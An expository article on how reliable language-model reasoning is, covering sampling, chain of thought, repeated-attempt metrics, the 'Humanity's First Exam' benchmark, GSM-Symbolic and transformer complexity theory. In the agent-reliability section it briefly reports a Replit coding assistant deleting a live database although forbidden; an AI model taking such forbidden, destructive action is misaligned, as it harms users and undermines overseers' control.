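# How reliable large language models' reasoning is, and how it compares with explicit symbolic or coded procedures

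## What does it mean for a language model to reason, and to reason reliably?

A large language model (a "model", for short) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. It can answer a question by first writing out an argument in ordinary language, and since 2022 this has become a standard way to get good results from models in mathematics, logic and programming. For decades before that, computers solved such problems by carrying out exactly the steps that a person had written as a program, a set of rules or a formal proof. The two methods fail in different ways. To compare them, we need to know what happens when a model answers and what "reliable" means, since people use the word in several senses.

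### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one token, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. This repeats until it picks a token that marks the end.

The software usually picks the next token at random, weighted by the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called the temperature controls how much the weights count. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model has written "328 × 80 = 26," and only three continuations have nonzero probability: "240", which is correct, at 90%, "420" at 6% and "200" at 4%. At temperature 1, the software picks a wrong token one time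 in ten. At temperature 0.5, the correct token's probability rises to 99.4%, and at temperature 2 it falls to 68%. The model continues from whichever token is picked, so one unlucky draw can change the rest of the answer. The same question can therefore get different answers on different occasions.

A model's answer may vary between runs even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it, and found that models which could solve a task often failed to solve it consistently. They attributed the remaining variation to causes such as rounding (the order in which a chip adds numbers changes the last digits) and the shifting load of other users' requests on the same server. A difference in the last digit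 matters only where two tokens are almost tied, but a long answer has many points where that can happen. Providers do not let users set the temperature for reasoning models, which are discussed below.

Developers also have a reason to keep some randomness when a model can make many attempts at a problem, because a more varied set of attempts is more likely to contain a correct one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that a small code-writing model did best at temperature 0.2 when it had one attempt at a problem and at 0.8 when it had a hundred.

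### What a chain of thought changes

Here is a word problem. A warehouse receives 347 crates of 286 bolts each and sends 19 crates back unopened. How many bolts does it keep? The answer is 328 × 286 = 93,808.

A model that answers directly has to write the leading digits of 93,808 first. Those digits depend on all the partial products and carries, so the network has to do the whole calculation internally, in the few passes it takes to write the number. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes in ordinary language before its answer. For this problem, the steps might be 347 − 19 = 328 crates; 328 × 200 = 65,600; 328 × 80 = 26,240; 328 × 6 = 1,968; and a total of 93,808. Each step is a small calculation, and writing it out gives the model more passes through the network. The result also stays in the text, where the model can use it for the next step.

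Chain-of-thought prompting had a forerunner in the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, which the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes as intermediate computations that helped mainly with programs. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) then showed that a model could write out intermediate steps without new training, using eight worked examples placed before the question. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, this more than doubled accuracy for the largest GPT and PaLM models of the time. On one-step problems, the method helped very little or lowered accuracy. Models much below 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than without the method.

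Wei and colleagues also tested why writing out steps helped. To see whether extra computation was enough, they replaced the steps with a row of dots, and accuracy stayed about the same as with no steps. To see whether the steps merely helped the model recall relevant knowledge, they put them after the answer, and that did not help either. For those models, then, both the content and the position of the steps mattered. The result about dots does not hold everywhere. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay from July 2026, describes work at New York University in which meaningless filler worked in place of readable steps. Whether the written steps are the ones that led to the answer is a separate and open question.

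Four months after Wei's paper, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples and added one sentence to the prompt, "Let's think step by step". With that sentence, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Accuracy on commonsense questions did not improve.

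Reasoning models turned this trick of phrasing into a trained habit. The first prominent one was OpenAI's o1. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company used reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its chain of thought productively: the developers reward attempts that succeed, and training makes such attempts more probable. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then published a recipe in detail. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team sampled 16 answers to each question and gave a reward for a correct final answer and another for the right format. It then scored each answer against its group,

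$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$. Answers with a positive score became more probable and the others less so. Randomness is essential to this, since 16 identical answers would all score the same and teach the model nothing. Over the course of training the first version, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, and its chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, with more checking and more fresh starts. The team had not shown it how to do either. Nor did any part of the reward look at the steps, so a chain with a mistake in the middle that happened to land on the right number earned as much as a sound one.

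Progress since then has been fast. Quanta Magazine reports that an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics, in May 2026.

### Three jobs inside one question

An explicit procedure is a program, rule set, solver or proof checker whose steps are fixed in advance and that anyone can inspect. The bolt calculation takes one line of Python code, `print((347 - 19) * 286)`, which prints 93808 every time it runs.

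A person or a model still has to write that line. Getting from the question to the number requires understanding the problem (19 crates go back, with everything in them), choosing a method (subtract first, then multiply by hundreds, tens and units), and executing it. Any one of these can fail while the other two succeed. The wrong answers below are invented for illustration.

| Wrong answer | What happened | Job that failed |
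|---|---|---|
| 99,223 | 347 × 286 − 19: nineteen bolts go back instead of nineteen crates | understanding |
| 61,648 | 300 × 200 + 20 × 80 + 8 × 6: hundreds times hundreds, tens times tens, units times units, and nothing else | choosing a method |
| 93,988 | a sound plan, but 328 × 80 comes out as 26,420 | execution |

All three errors can occur in a direct answer, where the reader sees only a number. They can also occur in a chain of thought, but there the reader may spot the line containing the mistake. The program prevents the error in 93,988 because the computer does the multiplication, but it doesn't prevent the other two. If the writer misreads the question and writes `print(347 * 286 - 19)`, the computer prints 99223 every time without an error message.

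Models make mistakes on both sides of this divide. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong GSM8K solutions by LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. In 46% of them, the chain of reasoning was right apart from a calculator error, a muddled symbol or one missing step. The other 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence. A perfect calculator could therefore have corrected fewer than half of these answers, though the model dates from 2022 and the categories don't match the three jobs exactly, since a missing step could belong to method or to execution. Wei and colleagues also read 50 solutions with the right final answer, and found that two had reached it through faulty reasoning and luck.

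Many systems now split the jobs between a model and ordinary software. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the code around a model its harness. The harness builds the prompts, calls tools such as a Python interpreter, and passes the results back to the model. The model and harness together make an agent. When an agent is asked about the bolts, the model can interpret the question and choose the method, while Python does the arithmetic. Much recent research on reliability tests agents rather than models alone, so its results describe the model and harness together.

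### The quarrel over the word "reasoning"

Researchers disagree about whether what language models do should be called reasoning. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025) says that models continue learned patterns without explicit symbolic inference, and so "do not reason in the human sense". Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Quanta Magazine that models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. He calls it "approximate retrieval". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the same magazine that the model in the unit distance proof was "reasoning like a human would", and he dismissed a well-known critical paper from Apple as the product of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. The dispute is partly about definitions and partly about what happens inside the network. Researchers can measure reliability without settling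 it, for example by asking the question about the bolts a hundred times, in ten different wordings, and counting the correct answers. Rabanser and colleagues take this approach, treating reliability as a measurable property of behaviour. But such tests cover only the kinds of question that somebody has tried, and confidence about other kinds depends on how the model gets its answers. For this reason, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants models to get the right answers for the right reasons.

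### Four meanings of "reliable"

In the loosest sense, a model reasons reliably if it is usually right. Accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly, measures this and is the figure developers most often publish. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) objects that accuracy is too often calculated from a single run.

A stricter meaning of reliability is that the model answers a question correctly every time it is asked, which requires more than consistency. For a question with success rate $p$, Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as $(2p-1)^2$, which is 0 when the model succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds. The score is also 1 when the model always fails, so a model that gives the wrong answer 99,223 on every run is perfectly consistent. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning on patient records, separates cases where all attempts agree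 on the correct verdict from cases where they all agree on a wrong one.

"Reliable" can also mean that the answer stays the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, which researchers call robustness. A model should give the same answer whether the warehouse "sends back" or "returns" its 19 crates. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing a model's accuracy on paraphrased instructions by its accuracy on the originals, capping the ratio at 1.

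The last meaning is that a model's stated confidence indicates whether its answer is correct, which can be measured without assuming that the model has any inner awareness. One measure is calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. The other is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for deciding which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the latest. Discrimination had improved on a customer-service test but not on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, where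 some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe what happens when a model gets several attempts at the same question. pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ are. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = p^k.$$

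If a model succeeds on 90% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 1 − 0.1⁴ = 99.99%, while the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.9⁴ = 65.6%.

Which of them matters depends on whether anything can pick out the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues took pass@k from earlier work on translating pseudocode and applied it to programs, where a set of tests can accept or reject each attempt. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Without such tests, most of the gain from extra attempts can disappear. For a further-trained version, the tests found a working program among the hundred attempts for 77.5% of problems, but choosing the attempt the model gave the highest average probability solved only 44.5%. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work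 such as customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and every attempt has to succeed.

In practice researchers run a question $n$ times, count $c$ successes, and ask what would happen in a random selection of $k$ of those runs:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Nine successes in ten runs give an estimated pass^4 of 126/210, or 60%. Raising the observed 90% success rate to the fourth power would give 65.6%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

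Both measures are averages over many questions, so they can hide differences between questions. Suppose a model scores 90% on a ten-question test. If it has a 90% chance on every question, pass^4 is 65.6%. If it always gets nine right and never the tenth, pass@4 and pass^4 are both 90%, and more attempts won't help. Results reported by Yao and colleagues in 2024 lie between these extremes. GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail customer-service tasks on one attempt and about 25% on all eight of eight. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so the model must have completed some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. Newer systems' results vary between attempts on some sets of tasks but not on others. On the programming tasks of *SWE Atlas* (2026), pass@3 scores are two to three times as high as pass^3 scores. On one class of tasks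 in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 are equal, so it must have got each task right on all three attempts or on none.

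## Do models give the right answer every time they are asked?

The best models of late 2026 come close to answering easy questions correctly every time. The most direct evidence is Humanity's First Exam (HFE), a set of simple questions that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. According to the press report *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 97.8% of its answers correct. Its score fell to 92.4% when it got credit for a question only if it answered that question and three close variants correctly every time.

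### Sixteen right answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

The prompts form 136 families. Each family has an original question (the seed) and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Each model answered every prompt six times. Faisal reports that the models had no web search and could not run code. The scores therefore describe the models alone, without an agent harness.

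The main score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on all four of four attempts. If the attempts are independent and $p_i$ is the chance of a correct answer to prompt $i$, then

$$\text{family pass}^\wedge 4 = p_1^4\,p_2^4\,p_3^4\,p_4^4.$$

That takes sixteen correct answers, so a model with a 99% chance of answering each prompt correctly would pass only 85% of families, and one with a 90% chance would pass only 18.5%. Under the usual formula for estimating pass^k from a larger number of runs, a prompt answered correctly in five out of six runs gets a pass^4 of 5/15. One mistake among the 24 answers to a family would therefore reduce the family's credit by two-thirds.

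Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, including smaller and faster ones. The top five answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, had the lowest family pass^4 score of the five, 80.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. As the arithmetic above shows, a model that is right nine times out of ten could still score 18.6%.

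Astra's mistakes must cluster in a small number of families, much as GPT-4o's failures clustered in certain customer-service tasks. If Astra had a 97.8% chance of success on every prompt, it would have passed only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), fewer than it did. Clustered mistakes are easier to manage than scattered ones if the user knows which questions cause them. Otherwise, the user will see the model answer many questions correctly and then get one wrong with no change in tone.

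All of the top five models solved every family at least once, so each scored 100% on what the researchers call family pass@4. The researchers ask whether models fail easy tasks because they lack the ability or because they don't use it consistently, and these scores seem to favour inconsistency. But luck can also produce a high pass@4 when a question has few plausible answers. If a picture shows four mugs, a model that is equally likely to answer three, four or five will say "four" at least once in four attempts about 80% of the time, even though it can't count them.

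People also make mistakes on these questions, so Astra's 92.4% should not be compared with a human score of 100%. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, and that the raters' average accuracy was 90.8% on a single attempt. Astra did better, with 97.8% on single attempts. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of answering each prompt correctly would pass only about 21% of families. But human mistakes are probably not independent, and someone who sees the same picture four times will remember it.

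The scores also have a margin of error because they are based on only 136 families. To estimate it, the researchers recalculated the score 10,000 times, each time using 136 families drawn at random from the set, with repeats allowed. A rough calculation that treats each family as passed or failed gives a 95% margin of about 4.5 percentage points either way for Astra and nearly 7 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Chance variation in which families were included is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap between them, but it could easily explain a gap of two or three points between neighbours on the leaderboard.

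### Most of the mistakes concern pictures

HFE is only partly a test of reasoning. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 prompts with an image and 228 with text alone. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers. They included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). If all the perception errors occurred on prompts with images, as one would expect, models went wrong at least about twice as often on image prompts as on text prompts.

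Kelly and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks, probably because a chain of thought can only use what the network has already extracted from the picture. If the network has detected only three of the four mugs without steam, reasoning longer about those three won't reveal the fourth. In a text question, everything relevant is in the prompt as tokens, so the model can go back over it to recount letters or redo a sum.

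The headline gap therefore tells us more about models' visual perception than about their reasoning. The text questions also cover some skills much more heavily than others. Thirteen families of questions test whether a model obeys awkward restrictions on its answer, such as an instruction not to do what it would naturally do. Eight test whether it can manipulate symbols strictly by rule while ignoring their meaning. Only three families, with twelve prompts in total, test basic arithmetic, so HFE is weak evidence on whether a model can be trusted with arithmetic like that in the warehouse example.

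### How the questions were chosen

The researchers started with posts on X and Reddit in which users had shared absurd mistakes by new models, not with a random sample of the questions people ask. They built a pilot set of 500 prompts, used it to identify 23 separate skills, and then wrote new seeds for each skill. Each seed had to be simple to explain, easy for people, and shocking when a model got it wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four attempts.

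Because of this last condition, the test contains only questions that a model had already answered incorrectly. Astra's 7.6% shortfall therefore doesn't estimate how often it would fail in ordinary use, where most easy questions would not have qualified for the test. The condition was mild, however, because five models each made four attempts, giving a seed twenty chances to produce an error. Even a question that every model answers correctly 98% of the time would qualify about a third of the time. The panel, from May and June 2026, also consisted of models older than those at the top of the final ranking: Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

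Google DeepMind was ranking models from its competitors OpenAI and Anthropic. It also keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private, which prevents other developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from inspecting most of the test. The results show little sign that Google favoured itself, since OpenAI's models took first and second place on single attempts. The panel had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which could even have given OpenAI a slight advantage. If models from one company share weaknesses, the seeds will contain more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's.

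According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the leading models made significant progress on the exam over the preceding six months. Google is also running a public competition until 15 December for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If later versions of the exam include these questions, scores may drop even if no model has become worse, so comparisons over time will have to use a fixed set of questions.

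### The same problem with new numbers

Miscounting mugs is a weakness in one area that better image processing might fix. A lack of robustness is a different problem. The best-known study of it in mathematics, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems on which chain-of-thought prompting was first shown to work.

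A template keeps the wording of a problem and replaces its names and numbers with variables. For the warehouse problem, the template would have variables for the number of crates received, the number returned and the number of bolts in each crate, and would require that the warehouse return no more crates than it received. The team generated 50 versions of every problem, which gave them 50 test sets of 100 questions. They kept the numbers in roughly the original range to test reasoning rather than hard arithmetic. The models ran at temperature zero, so differences between the sets came from the questions, not random sampling.

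The team tested 25 models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview. Every model's score varied from set to set. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Twenty-one of the 25 models scored higher on the original 100 problems than they typically did on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest this is because some GSM8K questions were in the training data. The drop from the original problems to the new versions was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B.

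The spread between sets is weaker evidence of fragile reasoning than it looks, because chance alone could produce it. Suppose a model gets 85% of all versions right, with its mistakes falling at random. Its score on a set of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 16 points apart. Any solver that is often but not always right could therefore show gaps of 12 or 15 points. These gaps do confirm that a right answer to one version doesn't guarantee a right answer to the next. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the drop in scores from the original problems to the variants, because so many models' scores fell. Yet all the models faced the same 100 originals, and if those happened to be a little easier than their variants, every model would have tended to score higher on them.

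Each clause added to a problem lowered average accuracy and widened the spread between sets. One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. A harder version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, for a total of $24, and the hardest also takes 25% off bills above $10, which leaves $18.

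The most striking results came from adding a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65% on questions of this type, and o1-preview's also dropped significantly. Most models did not recover the lost accuracy when shown eight worked versions of the same problem that left out the irrelevant clause, though a few weaker models improved a great deal.

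Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were not reasoning formally but reproducing solution patterns from their training data, in which a remark that a few items are unusual usually calls for subtracting them. A more charitable reading is that the models treated every number as relevant, as a pupil might. That assumption is usually right, because school problems rarely contain irrelevant details. On either reading, the error is in understanding the problem, since the arithmetic in the two wrong answers is correct.

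The models in the study are now obsolete, and most of the open ones were small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, so the results can't show how a 2026 model would handle the problem about Oliver's kiwis. HFE applies the same idea to current models more strictly, requiring each model to solve every variant repeatedly. Astra's 92.4% suggests that harmless changes to a question affect the best models far less than they affected the models of 2024. The comparison is loose, because HFE has few arithmetic problems and more than half of its prompts depend on a picture.

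### When the model acts as well as answers

An agent that handles refunds or edits files takes many actions for each task, and it can be unreliable in ways that a score for its final answer doesn't measure. Rabanser and colleagues derived twelve measures of reliability, in four groups, from how engineers define it in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing.

| Property | What the measures capture |
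|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated runs agree in their outcome, in which actions the agent takes and in what order, and in cost and time |
| Robustness | whether accuracy holds up when a tool fails, when data arrive in a different format, or when the user rephrases the request |
| Predictability | whether stated confidence matches the success rate and separates successes from failures |
| Safety | how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results |

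The measures of action are new compared with tests such as HFE. Suppose an agent looks up an order, checks the refund policy and pays the refund, but on a second run checks the policy before looking up the order. Both runs pay the same refund and contain the same actions in the same proportions, so the agent scores 1 for its choice of actions. To score the sequence of actions, Rabanser and colleagues count the insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divide by the length of the longer sequence, and subtract the result from 1. In this example, two changes are needed across three actions, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The difference may be harmless here, but an auditor who has to certify how the company grants refunds would need to examine both sequences. The researchers suggest leaving these measures out for open-ended creative work, where variety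 may be welcome.

Rabanser and colleagues mainly found that reliability improved much less than accuracy. Across the 15 models, the overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over time, and the major developers' models had similar scores. This is hard to reconcile with Google's report of rapid progress on HFE, but the two tests differ considerably. HFE consists of single questions, and its top-scoring models are newer than any that Rabanser and colleagues tested.

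A model's consistency on a set of tasks has to rise as its accuracy on them approaches 100%, so consistency is only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. A model that succeeds on half its tasks overall can have a consistency score anywhere from 0 to 1, but a model with 97.8% accuracy can't score below (2 × 0.978 − 1)², or 0.91, because it has so few failures.

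Their robustness measure can also miss failures, because it compares only totals. If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks with the original instructions and 80 with paraphrased ones, the ratio is 1, a perfect score. But the 20 tasks it failed in each round may all be different, in which case rewording changed the outcome of 40 tasks. HFE's scoring by families would detect this, since a model gets credit only when it solves every version of a question.

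Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. They calculate safety by multiplying the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the harm, then subtracting the result from 1. An agent that does the worst possible damage in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor breach, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of tasks. Few companies would consider these agents equally safe, so the researchers treat any decline in safety as a concern, whatever happens to the other scores. They cite several cases of harm in actual use, including a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it.

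For comparison, they cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Tests of this size are too small to show reliability anywhere near that level. If a model passed all 136 HFE families without a mistake, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with failure on about 2% of similar families.

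## What can a language model compute in principle?

A test such as HFE shows how particular models do on particular questions. Theorists ask whether any model of the same design, however well trained, could solve a given kind of problem. They treat the network as a computer and compare it with simpler ones that mathematicians have studied for decades.

### A fixed amount of work for each token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token by combining the numbers that the layer below produced for that token and earlier ones (a step called attention), then doing a further small calculation for each token separately. A layer can process all the tokens in a question at the same time, which makes transformers quick to train on parallel chips. But its results feed only into the next layer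 up, so a network with 80 layers has 80 stages in which to get from the text to the next token, however long the question is.

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work of solving them grows with the length of the input, $n$. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit with polynomially many gates can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or majority (whether more than half of its inputs are 1). Majority gates allow a circuit to count, and even to multiply two long numbers. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in P. Most theorists believe that P is much larger, but nobody has proved it (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power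 of Transformers*).

A transformer's layers resemble the stages of such a circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that the network stores each internal number in a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the input's length. That is enough bits to number every position in the text (11 bits for 2,048 tokens). Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*, extended the result to far higher precision than is usable in practice.

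If TC⁰ is smaller than P, no transformer of this kind can solve all systems of linear equations without writing out intermediate steps. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their limits apply only to large enough inputs, so a transformer may well solve small systems directly. The limits also don't rule out a direct answer to the warehouse problem, because multiplication is in TC⁰.

### Five cups and a list of swaps

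Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone calls out pairs of positions to swap.

| Swap positions | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 4 and 5 | C E B A D |

The order of the swaps matters. If the first two were reversed, the third row of the table would be E A C D B instead of B E C D A. Whether the number of swaps is odd or even rules out half of the 120 possible rows, and a solver can determine that by counting. To choose among the other 60, it has to use the order of the swaps.

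*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a general version of this problem, in which each instruction may rearrange all five cups. The version with only swaps is just as hard, since any rearrangement of five cups takes at most four swaps. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the problem is among the hardest in NC¹, a class between TC⁰ and P whose circuits may get slowly deeper as the input grows. If a circuit with a fixed number of stages could solve it, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class, which theorists widely regard as impossible. If they are right, no transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can track the cups through arbitrarily long lists of swaps.

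A chain of thought removes this obstacle, because each row in the table depends only on the row before it and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe how a transformer could do this. Each token it writes stands for a complete state, here one of the 120 rows. To produce the next state, the network uses attention to count the states it has already written and find the matching swap in the question. Another part of the network acts as a lookup table that, given "B E C D A" and "swap 1 and 3", returns "C E B D A". The model writes this down and repeats the process, so each pass through the network has to carry out only one swap.

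### What a longer chain makes possible

The same method works for any algorithm. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's current position, then looks up what the machine last wrote there, so it never has to write out the whole tape. An algorithm that takes a million steps therefore takes about a million tokens.

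It follows that a transformer with polynomially many written steps can solve every problem in P. It can't solve any others, because an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer in polynomial time. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect this result and others for chains of different lengths:

| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
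| about log $n$ | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| about $n$ | every problem a Turing machine can solve in about $n$ steps, including the cups |
| up to any fixed power of $n$ | exactly the problems in P |
| unlimited | everything a Turing machine can compute |

A chain of about log $n$ steps adds little computational power because there are only polynomially many possible chains of that length. As Li and colleagues explain, a circuit could try all of them in parallel.

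The positive results assume idealised networks. Merrill and Sabharwal, for instance, assume that attention averages equally over the positions it selects, whereas real attention gives every position some weight. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a construction in which each written token gives the output of one gate, so $T$ tokens can reproduce any circuit with $T$ gates. This works even if the network's numbers have a fixed number of bits, but it may use a different network for each input length.

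In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied two school tasks: evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving linear equations. They used arithmetic modulo a prime, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that every number was a single token. If the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve these problems directly at every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial. But a small transformer can write out the usual working, using five layers for arithmetic or four for equations.

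These results also help explain the experiments in which researchers replaced the chain with dots. Dots are the same whatever the question, so they can't carry an intermediate result from one pass to the next. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Ceiling of a Task* that a transformer can do no better than the best circuit with a fixed number of stages if the chain is replaced with anything unrelated to its content. On problems that such circuits can solve, filler may still help by letting the network do more computation in parallel. This may be why filler helped in the New York University experiments but not in those of Wei and colleagues.

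### How short can a chain be?

Long chains of thought are slow and expensive for users, so developers would like to shorten them. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that some problems don't allow much shortening. Their simplest example is parity, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. The obvious method is to write down, after each digit, whether the count so far is even or odd, and they proved that no chain that solves the problem can be shorter than this by more than a constant factor.

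The proof assumes "hard" attention, in which each attention unit uses only the position with the highest score. Fixing some of the input digits can restrict which positions the units use, so that each calculation depends on only a few of the remaining digits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing a few more digits determines every token in the chain, and therefore the answer, while many input digits are still free to change. Such a chain can't compute parity, because changing any single digit changes the correct answer.

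Amiri and colleagues found similar limits for other tasks. Multiplying two $N$-digit numbers takes a chain at least proportional to $N$. The school method takes about $N^2$ steps, but they give a chain of about $N \log N$. Finding the median of $N$ numbers also takes about $N$ steps. These limits describe the worst case and don't depend on any conjecture. But real models use a softer form of attention, and it is an open problem whether this would allow much shorter chains that a model could also learn. According to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), few lower bounds on chain length are known.

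A chain of thought can be too long to use even if its length is only polynomial in the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for deciding whether one-way streets lead from one place to another takes about $n^2$ steps for an input of length $n$. An input of length 1,000 would therefore need about a million tokens, which is more than the 256,000 that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example of a real model's context window.

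### Suitable weights may exist without training finding them

When theorists prove that a transformer can solve a problem, they show that suitable weights (parameters) exist. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their positive results don't imply that a model can learn to use its steps well.

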